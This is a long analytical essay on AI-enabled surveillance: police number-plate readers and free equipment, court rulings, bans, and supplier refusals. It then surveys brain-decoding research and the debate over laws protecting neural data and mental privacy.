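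Mature democracies averaged 18.2 purchases of surveillance AI each, compared with 8.5 for the other group, partly because they are richer.

Low prices don't obviously explain China's sales. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from elsewhere $21.5 million. But the researchers knew the value of only about 5% of deals, and a similar sum may have bought more cameras from one seller than another. They also relied largely on public announcements, so they would have missed secret sales.

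### Free equipment for American police

If price were the main obstacle, police should adopt tools they had turned down once those tools are free. Police in at least one American city have done so. *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost* (Lipton and Hamid, 2026) describes how suppliers, donors and the federal government give police surveillance equipment at no initial charge. Lipton and Hamid work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against much of this technology.

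Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided not to pay $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and often raised false alarms there. They kept using it after the company offered it free. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a network of number-plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles and record the plate, time and place. After that, the city owes about $39,000 a year.

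Police also avoid scrutiny when they get surveillance tools for free. According to EFF, many places don't require police to seek outside approval for a free trial, so residents may not know that one is happening. The billionaire Chris Larsen gave $9.4 million towards a centre where San Francisco's police bring together their surveillance data. In a city that reviews surveillance mainly when the police ask for money, a very cheap tool could go unnoticed for the same reason as a free one. The fall in costs described in the previous section may therefore weaken public oversight.

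In May 2025 Denver's city council voted unanimously, for reasons other than cost, against a $666,000 extension of its contract for number-plate readers. The vote followed weeks of protest about sharing data with federal immigration authorities. The mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them.

Lipton and Hamid don't estimate how much police equipment arrives free, and they chose cases that support their campaign. Their account is still good evidence that price matters to police departments, because suppliers and grant programmes work hard to spare them the cost. But someone always pays for the equipment, and the suppliers expect the police to start paying once they depend on the system.

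### Number-plate readers since 2025

Number-plate readers are more than 50 years old and have been used in the United States since 1998 (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026, *EFF’s State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*). Flock Safety, now the largest supplier, was founded in 2017. In mid-2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) estimated that Flock had between 80,000 and 100,000 devices in the country, that more than 5,000 police agencies used them, and that they made over 20 billion scans a month, Common Dreams reported. With roughly 280 million vehicles on American roads, that is about 70 scans per vehicle every month.

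About 3,900 police agencies ran more than 12 million searches of these records in the eleven months to October 2025, according to Hamid (2025), in *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses*.

The technology existed long before it became common, so its invention can't explain the recent growth. Grants and cheaper cameras, software and mobile connections probably contributed. Flock's network is another likely cause, because one search can cover more than 83,000 cameras across most of the country. A town that buys a few cameras gains access to many others, and each new town makes the network more useful to the rest. This would encourage police to join even if camera prices never fell.

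### Does one more paper matter?

Some researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020 argued that their work could do little harm because similar tools already existed. Applied to surveillance, the argument is that someone who wants to watch people can already use existing software, that a new paper improves that software only slightly, and that another group would soon publish much the same improvement. On this view, withholding the paper would protect nobody and would deprive its legitimate users of some benefit.

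Small improvements add up, which weakens the argument that a single paper hardly matters. Suppose that each of 100 papers reduces the computation needed to recognise a face by 2%. The argument would be true of each paper, but together they would leave about 13% of the original computation, a more than sevenfold saving. Some papers also contribute much more than 2%. Saha and colleagues' face detector cut computation about fivefold without much loss of accuracy, and made detection possible on a kind of chip that couldn't have run the earlier versions. A capability that already exists in a data centre may therefore still be new on a battery-powered sensor.

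The argument also applies to benefits. A slightly smaller model that adds too little to help a stalker also adds too little to protect the privacy of someone's photographs. Researchers can't consistently take credit for the benefit while dismissing the harm as something that would have happened anyway.

The claim that someone else would publish the improvement is harder to answer. Abeba Birhane, who worked on the patent study, suggested in an announcement by Trinity College Dublin that computer vision researchers could exercise "the right to conscientious objection". Joseph Redmon had already done so. He created YOLO, an object detector fast enough for live video because it examines a whole picture in a single pass. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the privacy concerns.

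Other developers continued YOLO without him, releasing a fourth version that April, a fifth in June and many more since. In a popular line of research with published code, one person's departure evidently makes little difference to what becomes available. Redmon might reply that he was deciding what to do with his own time, and that many researchers refusing at once could have a larger effect. Nobody has tried that on a large enough scale to find out.

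### Courts and warrants

A single researcher can do little, so restraints on the people who buy and operate the technology may matter more. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records without one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phone tracking is "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods. Justice Alito had made a similar point about GPS in 2012.

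A warrant requirement limits surveillance partly by restoring labour that technology has removed. Hamid reports that police in San Jose and elsewhere in California searched San Jose's number-plate records 3,965,519 times between June 2024 and June 2025, or about 10,500 times a day. If an officer had spent an hour applying for a warrant before each search, at $50 an hour, the applications would have cost almost $200 million. The police would have had to drop most of those searches and keep the ones that mattered.

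*Carpenter* doesn't settle whether those searches need a warrant, because the judges said they weren't questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose in November 2025 to challenge the searches. The ruling also leaves a gap, because an agency that can buy location records from companies may not need to demand them.

### Bans and cancelled contracts

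The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of surveillance regardless of their cost. Since February 2025 it has banned companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

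Weaker rules apply to searching recorded footage for a face. Garcia and Katirai point out that the act also exempts military uses, so an army may use software that would be illegal for an employer. The bans are less than two years old, so it is too early to tell whether they have reduced surveillance.

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin restricted it in 2020. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that officers in both cities had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The restrictions didn't end police access to the technology, but they probably still prevented routine use, because asking another force to run a search takes time.

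Opposition to number-plate readers has grown since then. *Local Communities Are Winning Against ALPR Surveillance* (Hamid, 2025) describes successful campaigns in Austin, Cambridge and Eugene, and reports that a committed supporter on the city council helped. By September 2026 more than 130 cities in 20 states had ended their contracts with Flock, according to *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026). That November, voters in a couple of communities rejected the cameras, according to *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026).

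These decisions show that a community can refuse surveillance it could afford. They are few compared with the more than 5,000 agencies that use Flock's cameras, and residents of a city without the cameras may still be recorded when they drive through a neighbouring one. San Francisco decided in September 2026 to keep its cameras, with safeguards that Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) consider inadequate in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*. Flock has meanwhile increased its donations to associations of mayors and other local officials, according to Sledge's *Flock Donations to Local Politicians’ Groups Skyrocket* (2026).

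### Licences and refusals by suppliers

Developers can also forbid surveillance in the licences under which they release their work. For example, the licence for BLOOM, the language model that volunteers run together through Petals, prohibits using the model to predict from people's writing whether they will commit a crime. But anyone can download the weights and run the model where the developers can't see how it is used. The licence may deter companies that worry about legal action or their reputation, but it is unlikely to stop a secret police force.

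A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more control, because it can cut off a customer. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can already buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to permit.

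In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence department moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. On the day of the order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

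## What can brain decoding reveal about a person's thoughts?

Brain recordings might show what people have kept to themselves, whereas cameras, location records and forum posts show what they have done or written. In 2020, Jain and colleagues warned that their work could affect mental privacy, meaning a person's control over access to their thoughts and other mental states. Theirs was an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from what a person hears or sees, so it couldn't read anyone's thoughts. A decoder works in the other direction, using brain activity to predict what a person hears, sees or imagines.

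### Mapping the brain by timescale

Jain and colleagues had six people listen to 27 spoken stories, about 57,900 words, in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Every two seconds, the scanner recorded a value for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The researchers ran the transcripts through a language model and used its internal numbers at each word to predict each voxel's signal. They fitted the predictions on 26 stories and tested them on the remaining one.

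The language model was of an older type made up of units that carry information from one word to the next. Normally training determines how quickly each unit forgets. If a voxel's signal follows a particular unit, it is then hard to tell whether that part of the brain is responding to the last three words or the last fifty. Jain and colleagues instead gave each unit in one layer a fixed timescale, T, measured in words. At each new word, a unit keeps a share of roughly e^(−1/T) of its stored information, which is 78% for a timescale of 4 words and 97% for 32 words. The researchers could then calculate a timescale for each voxel, T_v:

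T_v = exp( Σ β_p² log T_p / Σ β_p² )

Here T_p is the timescale of unit p, and β_p is the weight that the voxel's prediction gives to that unit. The result is an average in which heavily weighted units count most. If a voxel has a weight of 2 on a unit with a timescale of 4 words and a weight of 1 on a unit with a timescale of 32 words, the voxel's timescale is about 6 words.

Voxels in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, had short timescales. Timescales grew longer towards the parietal and prefrontal areas, which broadly agrees with earlier experiments that used scrambled stories. This map made the model interpretable. Across the whole cortex, the model's predictions were about as accurate as those of similar models.

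### Turning an encoding model into a decoder

Three of the researchers, Shailee Jain, Amanda LeBel and Alexander Huth, went on to build a decoder with Jerry Tang, which they published in May 2023. It combines an encoding model with a language model through a standard rule of probability:

P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) × P(S)

R is the recorded brain response, S is a sequence of words, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A decoder needs the left side, the probability that the person heard those words given the scan. P(R | S) measures how well the words explain the scan. To estimate it, the encoding model predicts the response the words would produce, and the software compares this prediction with the real recording. The language model estimates P(S), which is how likely the words are as ordinary English.

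Suppose a decoder is choosing between "I missed the bus" and "I missed the boat". The language model gives them probabilities of 0.006 and 0.003, so the bus sentence is twice as likely before the scan is taken into account. But the scan fits the boat sentence better, with P(R | S) at 0.5 compared with 0.2 for the bus sentence. Multiplying each sentence's two probabilities gives 0.0012 for the bus sentence and 0.0015 for the boat sentence, so the decoder picks "I missed the boat".

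No computer could score every possible sentence, so the decoder keeps a limited set of candidate sequences. The language model generates continuations for each, the encoding model scores them, and the software keeps the most likely ones and repeats the process, as the news site The Decoder describes.

The language model matters because fMRI is slow. In the 2020 recordings, the storytellers spoke about six words between scans. The blood response to each word also lasts several seconds, so every scan mixes the effects of many words.

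### What the decoder recovered

*Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work, reports that three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. The researchers built a separate decoder for each person. The participants then listened to new stories. When one heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

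The decoder recovered some exact words but more often only the gist. Matuschak's notes on an early version of the paper list word error rates of 92% to 94%. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the original, so a good paraphrase scores badly. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) compared meaning instead. A decoder trained on ten hours of a person's own brain recordings scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. That rules out luck, but it doesn't measure how much of the story the decoder captured.

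The same decoders also worked on content that nobody had spoken aloud. When participants watched short silent films, the decoders produced general descriptions of the events. When participants imagined telling one of five brief stories, the researchers could identify which one from the output. Picking one story out of five is much easier than decoding an unknown thought, and the participants imagined the stories because the researchers had asked them to.

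One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed to the three participants, the 16 hours and the frequent errors, and thought there was "likely a very long way to go" before people need to worry about scanners detecting their thoughts.

### Resisting a decoder

Tang and colleagues tested whether a decoder could work without a person's cooperation. A decoder trained on one person's recordings failed on another person. By silently naming and imagining animals, or telling themselves a different story, participants could also stop a decoder trained on their own recordings from reproducing the story they were hearing.

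These results are good evidence that the 2023 system could not be used on people secretly, since it requires them to lie still in a scanner for 16 hours. The results are weaker evidence that it could not be used on someone under pressure, such as a prisoner or an employee, who might cooperate for fear of the consequences of refusing. Tang warned that "this could all change as technology gets better", according to Physics World.

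One result changed within two years, when Tang and Huth found a way to transfer a decoder between people. The new person watches the same silent films or listens to the same stories as the reference participants, whose brain scans were used to train the original decoders. Software learns to predict the activity of each voxel in a reference participant's brain from the voxels in the new person's brain. It can then convert the new person's scans into a form that the reference participant's decoder can use.

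With 70 minutes of stories from the new person, the transferred decoders scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance. With 70 minutes of silent films, they scored 8.3, more than half the score of a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. They also did better than decoders trained from scratch on the same small amount of data. The test used three people, each decoded with decoders transferred from the other two.

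The decoder is meant to help people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They may not understand hours of recorded stories, but they can watch a film. Airhart (2025), in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, reports that the published version needs about an hour of short videos, and that the results are still unusable if the person resists by thinking about something else.

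Cooperation still matters, but a person now has to cooperate for much less time and may not understand what they are agreeing to. Tang and Huth point out that using films hides the connection between the data a person provides and what someone can decode. A volunteer who agrees to watch cartoons might not expect the recordings to help reveal a story they hear later. In principle, scans from an unrelated film study could serve the same purpose, as long as the reference participants watched the same film. Whoever ran the decoder would still need to scan the person again to learn anything new.

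### Silent speech from implants

The strongest evidence about private thoughts comes from people with electrodes in their brains. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with paralysis in a trial of implants meant to restore communication. Such implants usually decode attempted speech, in which a person tries to speak even though the sounds aren't intelligible. Kunz and colleagues tested whether the electrodes also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves.

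In one test with seven short words, where guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, software identified one participant's silently spoken words 72.6% of the time. It was right 92.1% of the time for words that another participant heard. The pattern of brain activity for each word was similar whether the person tried to say it, imagined it, heard it or read it, but it was weaker when they weren't trying to speak.

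Three participants then silently spoke whole sentences that the researchers had given them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate was between 14% and 33%. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it was between 26% and 54%. These results are much closer to transcription than those of the 2023 fMRI decoder, but the participants were speaking silently on purpose and wanted the system to work.

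Some people would prefer a system that decodes inner speech because attempting to speak is tiring, but it could also expose words they meant to keep to themselves. Decoders trained only on attempted speech picked up inner speech better than chance in all three people tested. Kunz and colleagues therefore looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce.

In one experiment, a participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Software could use activity in one brain area to identify the arrow she was remembering at each position in the sequence. It couldn't do so when she had to remember a single arrow or copy a line drawing, which gave her less reason to repeat words to herself. The signal was stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows in words. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

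In another experiment, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen. Nobody told them to count in words, but the numbers the software decoded tended to rise as they counted. The researchers had limited the decoder to number words and made it predict each one separately, so it couldn't have produced the rising sequence by using the usual order of counting.

Kunz and colleagues also asked participants to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when people were thinking of something verbal, but most were gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish the output because they couldn't tell whether the few plausible phrases matched what people had thought. They never decoded a complete, intelligible sentence from free thought. They note that some people's private thoughts may not take the form of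 words.

Researchers tested two ways to stop a speech decoder from accidentally disclosing inner speech. In the first, they trained the decoder on attempted speech as usual but labelled recordings of inner speech as silence. This stopped the decoder from outputting inner speech without making it worse at decoding attempted speech, though they tested it only on stored recordings. In the second, the system decoded inner speech only after the user had silently said a keyword. In live tests with one participant, it detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy.

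Both safeguards are part of the software, so they protect the user from accidents but not from whoever controls the decoder. A company or hospital that maintained the implant could remove the password in an update, just as the operator of a camera that discards its pictures could reprogram it to keep them.

### Typed sentences and a misleading shortcut

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, without surgery, and is much faster than fMRI. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences. Their system, Brain2Qwerty v2, decoded new sentences with an average word error rate of 39%. For the best participant, half the decoded sentences had at most one error.

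People typed this content intentionally. An analysis of the system's first version suggested that it relied largely on signals for controlling movement, so someone who only thought of a sentence might produce much less usable signal. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the system also learns from typing, which its intended medical users can't do.

Decoding the words people hear has proved harder than it looked. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) gathered brain recordings from 723 people who read or listened to five million words. Their network receives three seconds of brain signal starting at each word and predicts all the words in a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, showed that much of the network's success has little to do with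 brain activity.

The three-second recordings overlap. If one word starts 0.2 seconds after another, the second recording is a copy of the first shifted by 0.2 seconds, plus a little extra at the end. The network can detect the shift and work out that the first word was short, which makes "the" a better guess than "tomorrow". Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this by replacing the brain recordings with artificial signals that had no connection to the speech. They measured accuracy on the 50 most common words:

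| What the network received | Words identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Real recordings, whole sentence at once | 22.3% |
| Artificial signals, whole sentence at once | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Real recordings, one word at a time | 9.5% |
| Artificial signals without overlap | 5.8% |

They found the same effect in another 32 people. Brain2Qwerty v2 uses deep learning instead of hand-built methods to find when events happen in the recording, so the flaw probably doesn't explain its results.

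Jayalath and Parker Jones then decoded each word separately and added a language model. The word error rate was 36.6% with five recordings of each word and 65.6% with one. The system chose from only 92 words, and it needed the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence. An eavesdropper with that information would usually have a recording of the speech already.

In *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment*, a third group, Caris, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026), used a decoder that ranks about 2,000 audio segments by how well they match a person's scans, instead of producing a transcript. The right segment was in the top ten about 43% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. This could help to show which of several programmes someone had listened to, but it can't find anything that isn't on the list.

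### Pictures seen and pictures imagined

Picture decoders work similarly. Software translates brain activity into the numbers that an image-generating model uses to describe a picture, and the model then draws it. *Dynadiff* (Careil, Benchetrit and King, 2025) reconstructed photographs from fMRI recordings of a single viewing. One reconstruction correctly placed a cat in a doorway. The four participants had each spent about 40 hours in the scanner and seen 10,000 photographs three times.

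Imagined pictures are harder to decode than seen ones, because the brain signal is weaker and nobody else can see the original. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) reviewed research up to September 2026. They compared published results for five decoders, using people's judgments of how well the reconstructions matched the pictures. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. They caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison.

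In every reviewed study that scored a reconstructed picture, the participant was recalling a particular image seen earlier. Recall is easier to test because researchers can compare the result with the original, but these studies don't show how well decoders would reconstruct pictures that people invent.

Image generators can also make failed decoding look successful. A modern generator produces a realistic picture whatever numbers it receives, and Zhang, Liang and Zhou cite work in which researchers obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and picking the best. A realistic picture is therefore not evidence that its content came from the person's brain, and neither is fluent text from a language model. If others treat such output as evidence, they may blame the person for something they never thought.

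Other groups have had some success by decoding meaning instead of visual detail. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* found that decoders trained on both pictures and captions did better on mental imagery than decoders trained on only one of them. PsyPost describes a "mind captioning" study in which participants watched short silent videos and later recalled them. Software converted their brain activity into a description of meaning, which a language model turned into a caption. Here too, participants recalled what the researcher had shown them.

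### Does interpretability add to the risk?

A decoder like the one from 2023 improves when its encoding model predicts brain activity more accurately, whether or not anyone can explain the predictions. The fixed timescales that Jain and colleagues introduced left overall accuracy about the same, so they offered decoders little benefit. Jain and colleagues also found a better way to match slowly changing units to the timing of the scans, which improved predictions in some brain areas and could therefore help a decoder.

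A map of the brain might still show an engineer where to put sensors on a smaller device. However, the 2023 decoder, which did not use a map of timescales, did much better than chance by most measures with signals from any one of three broad regions.

Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, combined 498 hours of recordings from 84 people who looked at pictures. Each doubling of the data improved accuracy by a similar amount, with no sign of a plateau. More data from the same person helped most, while adding more people helped little. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) reports the same result for speech, and Zhang, Levy and colleagues found for typing the same steady improvement with more data.

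Banville and colleagues estimated what an hour of recording costs: $550 for MEG, $935 for a standard fMRI scanner and $1,093 for a more powerful one. At those prices, and assuming that Tang and colleagues used a standard scanner, the recordings cost roughly:

| Content decoded | Recording time per person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Heard stories, own decoder | 16 hours | $15,000 |
| Heard stories, transferred decoder | 70 minutes | $1,100 |
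| Typed sentences | 10 hours | $5,500 |
| Seen photographs | 40 hours | $43,700 |

Transferring a decoder cuts the cost per person by more than 90%, to $1,100, although someone first has to pay for the reference participants. For most purposes, brain decoding is still a poor way to spy on someone, because it costs far more than the 4 cents spent on profiling a Reddit user from old comments with GPT-4, and the person has to lie in a scanner.

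Cheaper devices could make brain decoding easier to use outside a laboratory. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp and can be portable, costs about $263 an hour. Its signals are much noisier than those from MEG, and the first version of Brain2Qwerty got 67% of characters wrong with EEG, compared with 32% with MEG. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) presents evidence that EEG recordings carry some information about a sentence beyond what a language model could guess, but argues that compressed meaning, such as keywords, is a more realistic target than full sentences. Banville and colleagues found that deep learning's advantage over simpler methods was largest with the noisiest devices, so better models may matter most for the equipment that is easiest to use outside a laboratory.

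Progress in AI already improves brain decoders without more scanning. When Caris and colleagues described each audio segment by its text alone, their decoder put the right segment in its top ten 27.6% of the time. Adding descriptions from two existing audio models, whose developers may not have had brain scans in mind, raised this to 42.7% with the same brain recordings.

Encoding models are also becoming public. Anyone can download TRIBE v2, a model released in 2026 that predicts brain activity from video, sound and text. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* stresses that it can't read mental states. That is true of the model alone, but Tang and colleagues showed that adding a language model and a search can turn an encoding model into a decoder. Doing this with TRIBE v2 would still require brain recordings from the target person, and probably some way to adapt the model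 to that person's brain.

Interpretability can also help protect people. Kunz and colleagues found that attempted and inner speech differ in their average level of activity, which they call the motor-intent dimension. When they removed this difference from the data, their software confused the two much more often. Engineers can use the difference to build an implant that ignores inner speech. Someone could also use it to build one that detects inner speech, but they would need access to electrodes already in the person's brain.

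## Does mental privacy need protection of its own?

Mental privacy probably does need some protection of its own, because consent means little when an employer or a police force can make someone wear a recording device. It is less clear that this protection should cover only brain data. Decoding someone's thoughts still takes their cooperation and expensive equipment, while a company can already guess their mood or health from their smartwatch or messages.

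### The argument for new rights

In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights in response to technology that can record or alter people's brains: mental privacy, the freedom to use or refuse such technology, protection from harmful interference with the brain, and protection from changes to one's sense of identity. Later that year the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that brain data should stay private unless a person opts in to sharing it, and that governments should strictly regulate its sale. They also recommended federated learning and differential privacy as safeguards.

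*Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021) argues that brain data are different. Privacy normally depends on people choosing what to reveal. Someone whose every movement and message is on record can still keep an opinion to themselves. A brain recording might capture that opinion before the person has said or done anything, and people have little conscious control over the signals. Ienca and colleagues argue that existing law protects what people say and do better than what they leave unsaid.

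The point about control is only partly right. Nobody can consciously control their genetic data either, as Ienca and colleagues acknowledge, and people in the scanner could defeat a decoder by thinking about animals. But two people with implants gave away numbers as they silently counted shapes, though nobody had told them to count in words.

The argument about storage is stronger. A brain recording that reveals little today may reveal more once decoders improve, and whoever holds it can run the new decoder on it without asking the person recorded. Scans from an old study in which volunteers watched films could already, in principle, help adapt a decoder to one of those volunteers.

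### Whether existing rights are enough

Critics agree that thoughts deserve protection but doubt that this requires new rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects both privacy and freedom of thought. In 2023 the legal scholar Nora Hertz argued that courts could interpret freedom of thought to cover neurotechnology. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz warned in 2022 that adding specialised rights could devalue the established ones.

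Governments may interfere with privacy for good reason, which is why police with a warrant can read a suspect's diary, but the Covenant allows no restrictions on freedom of thought itself. A warrant would therefore be enough to search a brain recording if it counts as something like a diary, but not if it counts as thought. José M. Muñoz, who studies neurotechnology and law, has argued that brain privacy rights are not enough and that freedom of thought should be strengthened (Muñoz, writing for Tech Policy Press). But courts have had little occasion to apply that freedom to anything like a brain scan, so people relying on it would have to wait for judges to settle what it covers.

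Other critics think it is too early for rules. Ienca and colleagues themselves wrote in 2021 that non-invasive devices could not decode thoughts in detail and that many consumer devices had limited precision. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, note that recent picture decoders tend to produce spurious output, though they also treat privacy, consent and misuse as serious concerns. Rules written for mind-reading machines could burden medical research long before such machines exist. According to LexisNexis, the neurotechnology industry has complained that the new laws are too broad.

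This is a good objection to broad restrictions on research, but companies already collect recordings, so it is a weak objection to limits on keeping and selling them.

### Is "neural data" the right thing to protect?

A call centre manager who wants to know which workers are bored could buy headsets that record brain activity, or use software that tracks workers' eyes through their webcams and measures their typing speed. A law that restricts only the headsets would still allow the software, which is cheaper.

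Patrick Magee, Ienca and Nita Farahany made this argument in 2024 and proposed protecting a wider category, cognitive biometric data, which includes heart rate, eye movements and other signals that people can use to infer mental states. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, agrees that rules for neural data are necessary but far from sufficient, because people can learn so much about mental activity from other data. The profiling experiments support his view. Priva-See, for example, inferred one participant's attention disorder and medication from the contents of a phone.

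The wider category is hard to limit. If it includes anything from which someone could infer a mood, it includes most messages, photographs and shopping records, and the special rules would become general privacy law. Solove accepts something close to this and wants a radical change in how the law treats all personal data.

*Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), also by Muñoz, proposes another solution, regulating uses. The same recording of brain waves could help a researcher study epilepsy or help an employer decide whom to dismiss. A rule against the second use wouldn't hinder the first, and it could apply equally to webcam footage. But legislators would have to add harmful uses as companies invented them, whereas a rule about the data itself would apply from the start.

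### What headset makers keep

Most consumer headsets use EEG, and their makers sell them for purposes such as meditation, sleep and games. In April 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs, published a study of 30 companies' policies. Nearly all the companies had access to customers' brain data without meaningful limits, and almost two-thirds could share it with others in some circumstances.

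A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. But customers can't see what happens on the company's servers, so the policy is usually all they have to go on. The foundation also campaigns for neural data laws and helped develop Montana's.

The best-documented case is that of Guido Girardi, a Chilean doctor and former senator who bought a headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. According to The Transmitter, he chose the free licence, but only customers who paid for a "Pro" licence could see their own recordings. Emotiv kept the recordings on its servers even after a customer deleted their account, and its privacy policy let it share them with other companies for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved.

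Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and information from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, describes it as the first such ruling by any court.

The ruling shows that judges can enforce such a right, but it is weaker evidence that Chile needed a new one. Keeping data after a customer has left, and reusing it without specific consent, would also be hard to defend under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR has gaps, according to Ienca and colleagues. Recordings from a consumer headset may not count as health data, which gets stronger protection. Companies doing research can claim exemptions from some of the rules. The law also doesn't apply to anonymous data, although researchers have re-identified people from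 recordings of their brain activity.

### What the new laws cover

American states have moved fastest. By mid-2026 five had passed laws on companies' use of neural data, and Delaware's legislature had passed a bill that the governor had not yet signed (Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026)). California has since added a law on workplaces. Some of these laws cover only the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord, so they would not apply to a wristband that reads signals from the nerves controlling the hand.

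| Measure | What counts as neural data | Mental states inferred from other data, such as heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution, 2021 | Brain activity and information from it | Not mentioned |
| Colorado HB 24-1058, 2024 | Measurements of central or peripheral nerves, if used for identification | Not mentioned |
| California SB 1223, in force since January 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral nerves | Excluded |
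| Montana SB 163, in force since October 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral nerves | Excluded |
| Connecticut SB 1295, 2025 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Not mentioned |
| Vermont's law, 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1883, for workplaces from January 2027 | Measurements of central or peripheral nerves | Excluded, but a separate ban covers emotions |
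| Federal MIND Act, proposed in 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral nerves | Included in a proposed study |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Data about the nervous system | Covered as "indirect neural data" |

A state law that doesn't mention inferences from other data still bases its definition of neural data on measurements of nerves, so it probably wouldn't cover a guess about someone's mood from their typing. Some bills before state legislatures in early 2026 would cover such guesses, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*.

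Privacy laws in Colorado and California have opposite gaps in their protection of neural data. Colorado protects it as a kind of "biological data", which the law covers only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people (Future of Privacy Forum, *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, 2025). Its stricter rules therefore don't apply to a headset maker that estimates how anxious its customers are without using the recordings to identify anyone. California applies its stricter rules only to companies that use neural data to infer characteristics about a person (Spivack and Victory, *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, 2025). Those rules would cover the anxiety scores, but perhaps not a headset that uses brain waves only to log people in.

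The laws also differ in the powers they give people and in what they cover. Californians can see, correct and delete their data, limit its use and stop its sale, but they have to ask, according to Collins's *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026). Montana requires companies to get express consent before they collect the data, and again before they use it for marketing or research. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls Montana's rules the most extensive of any state law then in force. Vermont's law applies to companies that handle neural data from as few as 3,000 people, regardless of revenue, but exempts much of the data that health-care providers hold, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026).

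The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44* (2025) describes a bill that would have gone further by requiring companies to use data from a brain-computer interface only for the purpose for which they collected it, and then delete it. This would have directly addressed the risk that a better decoder could later extract more from stored data. The bill failed in February 2026.

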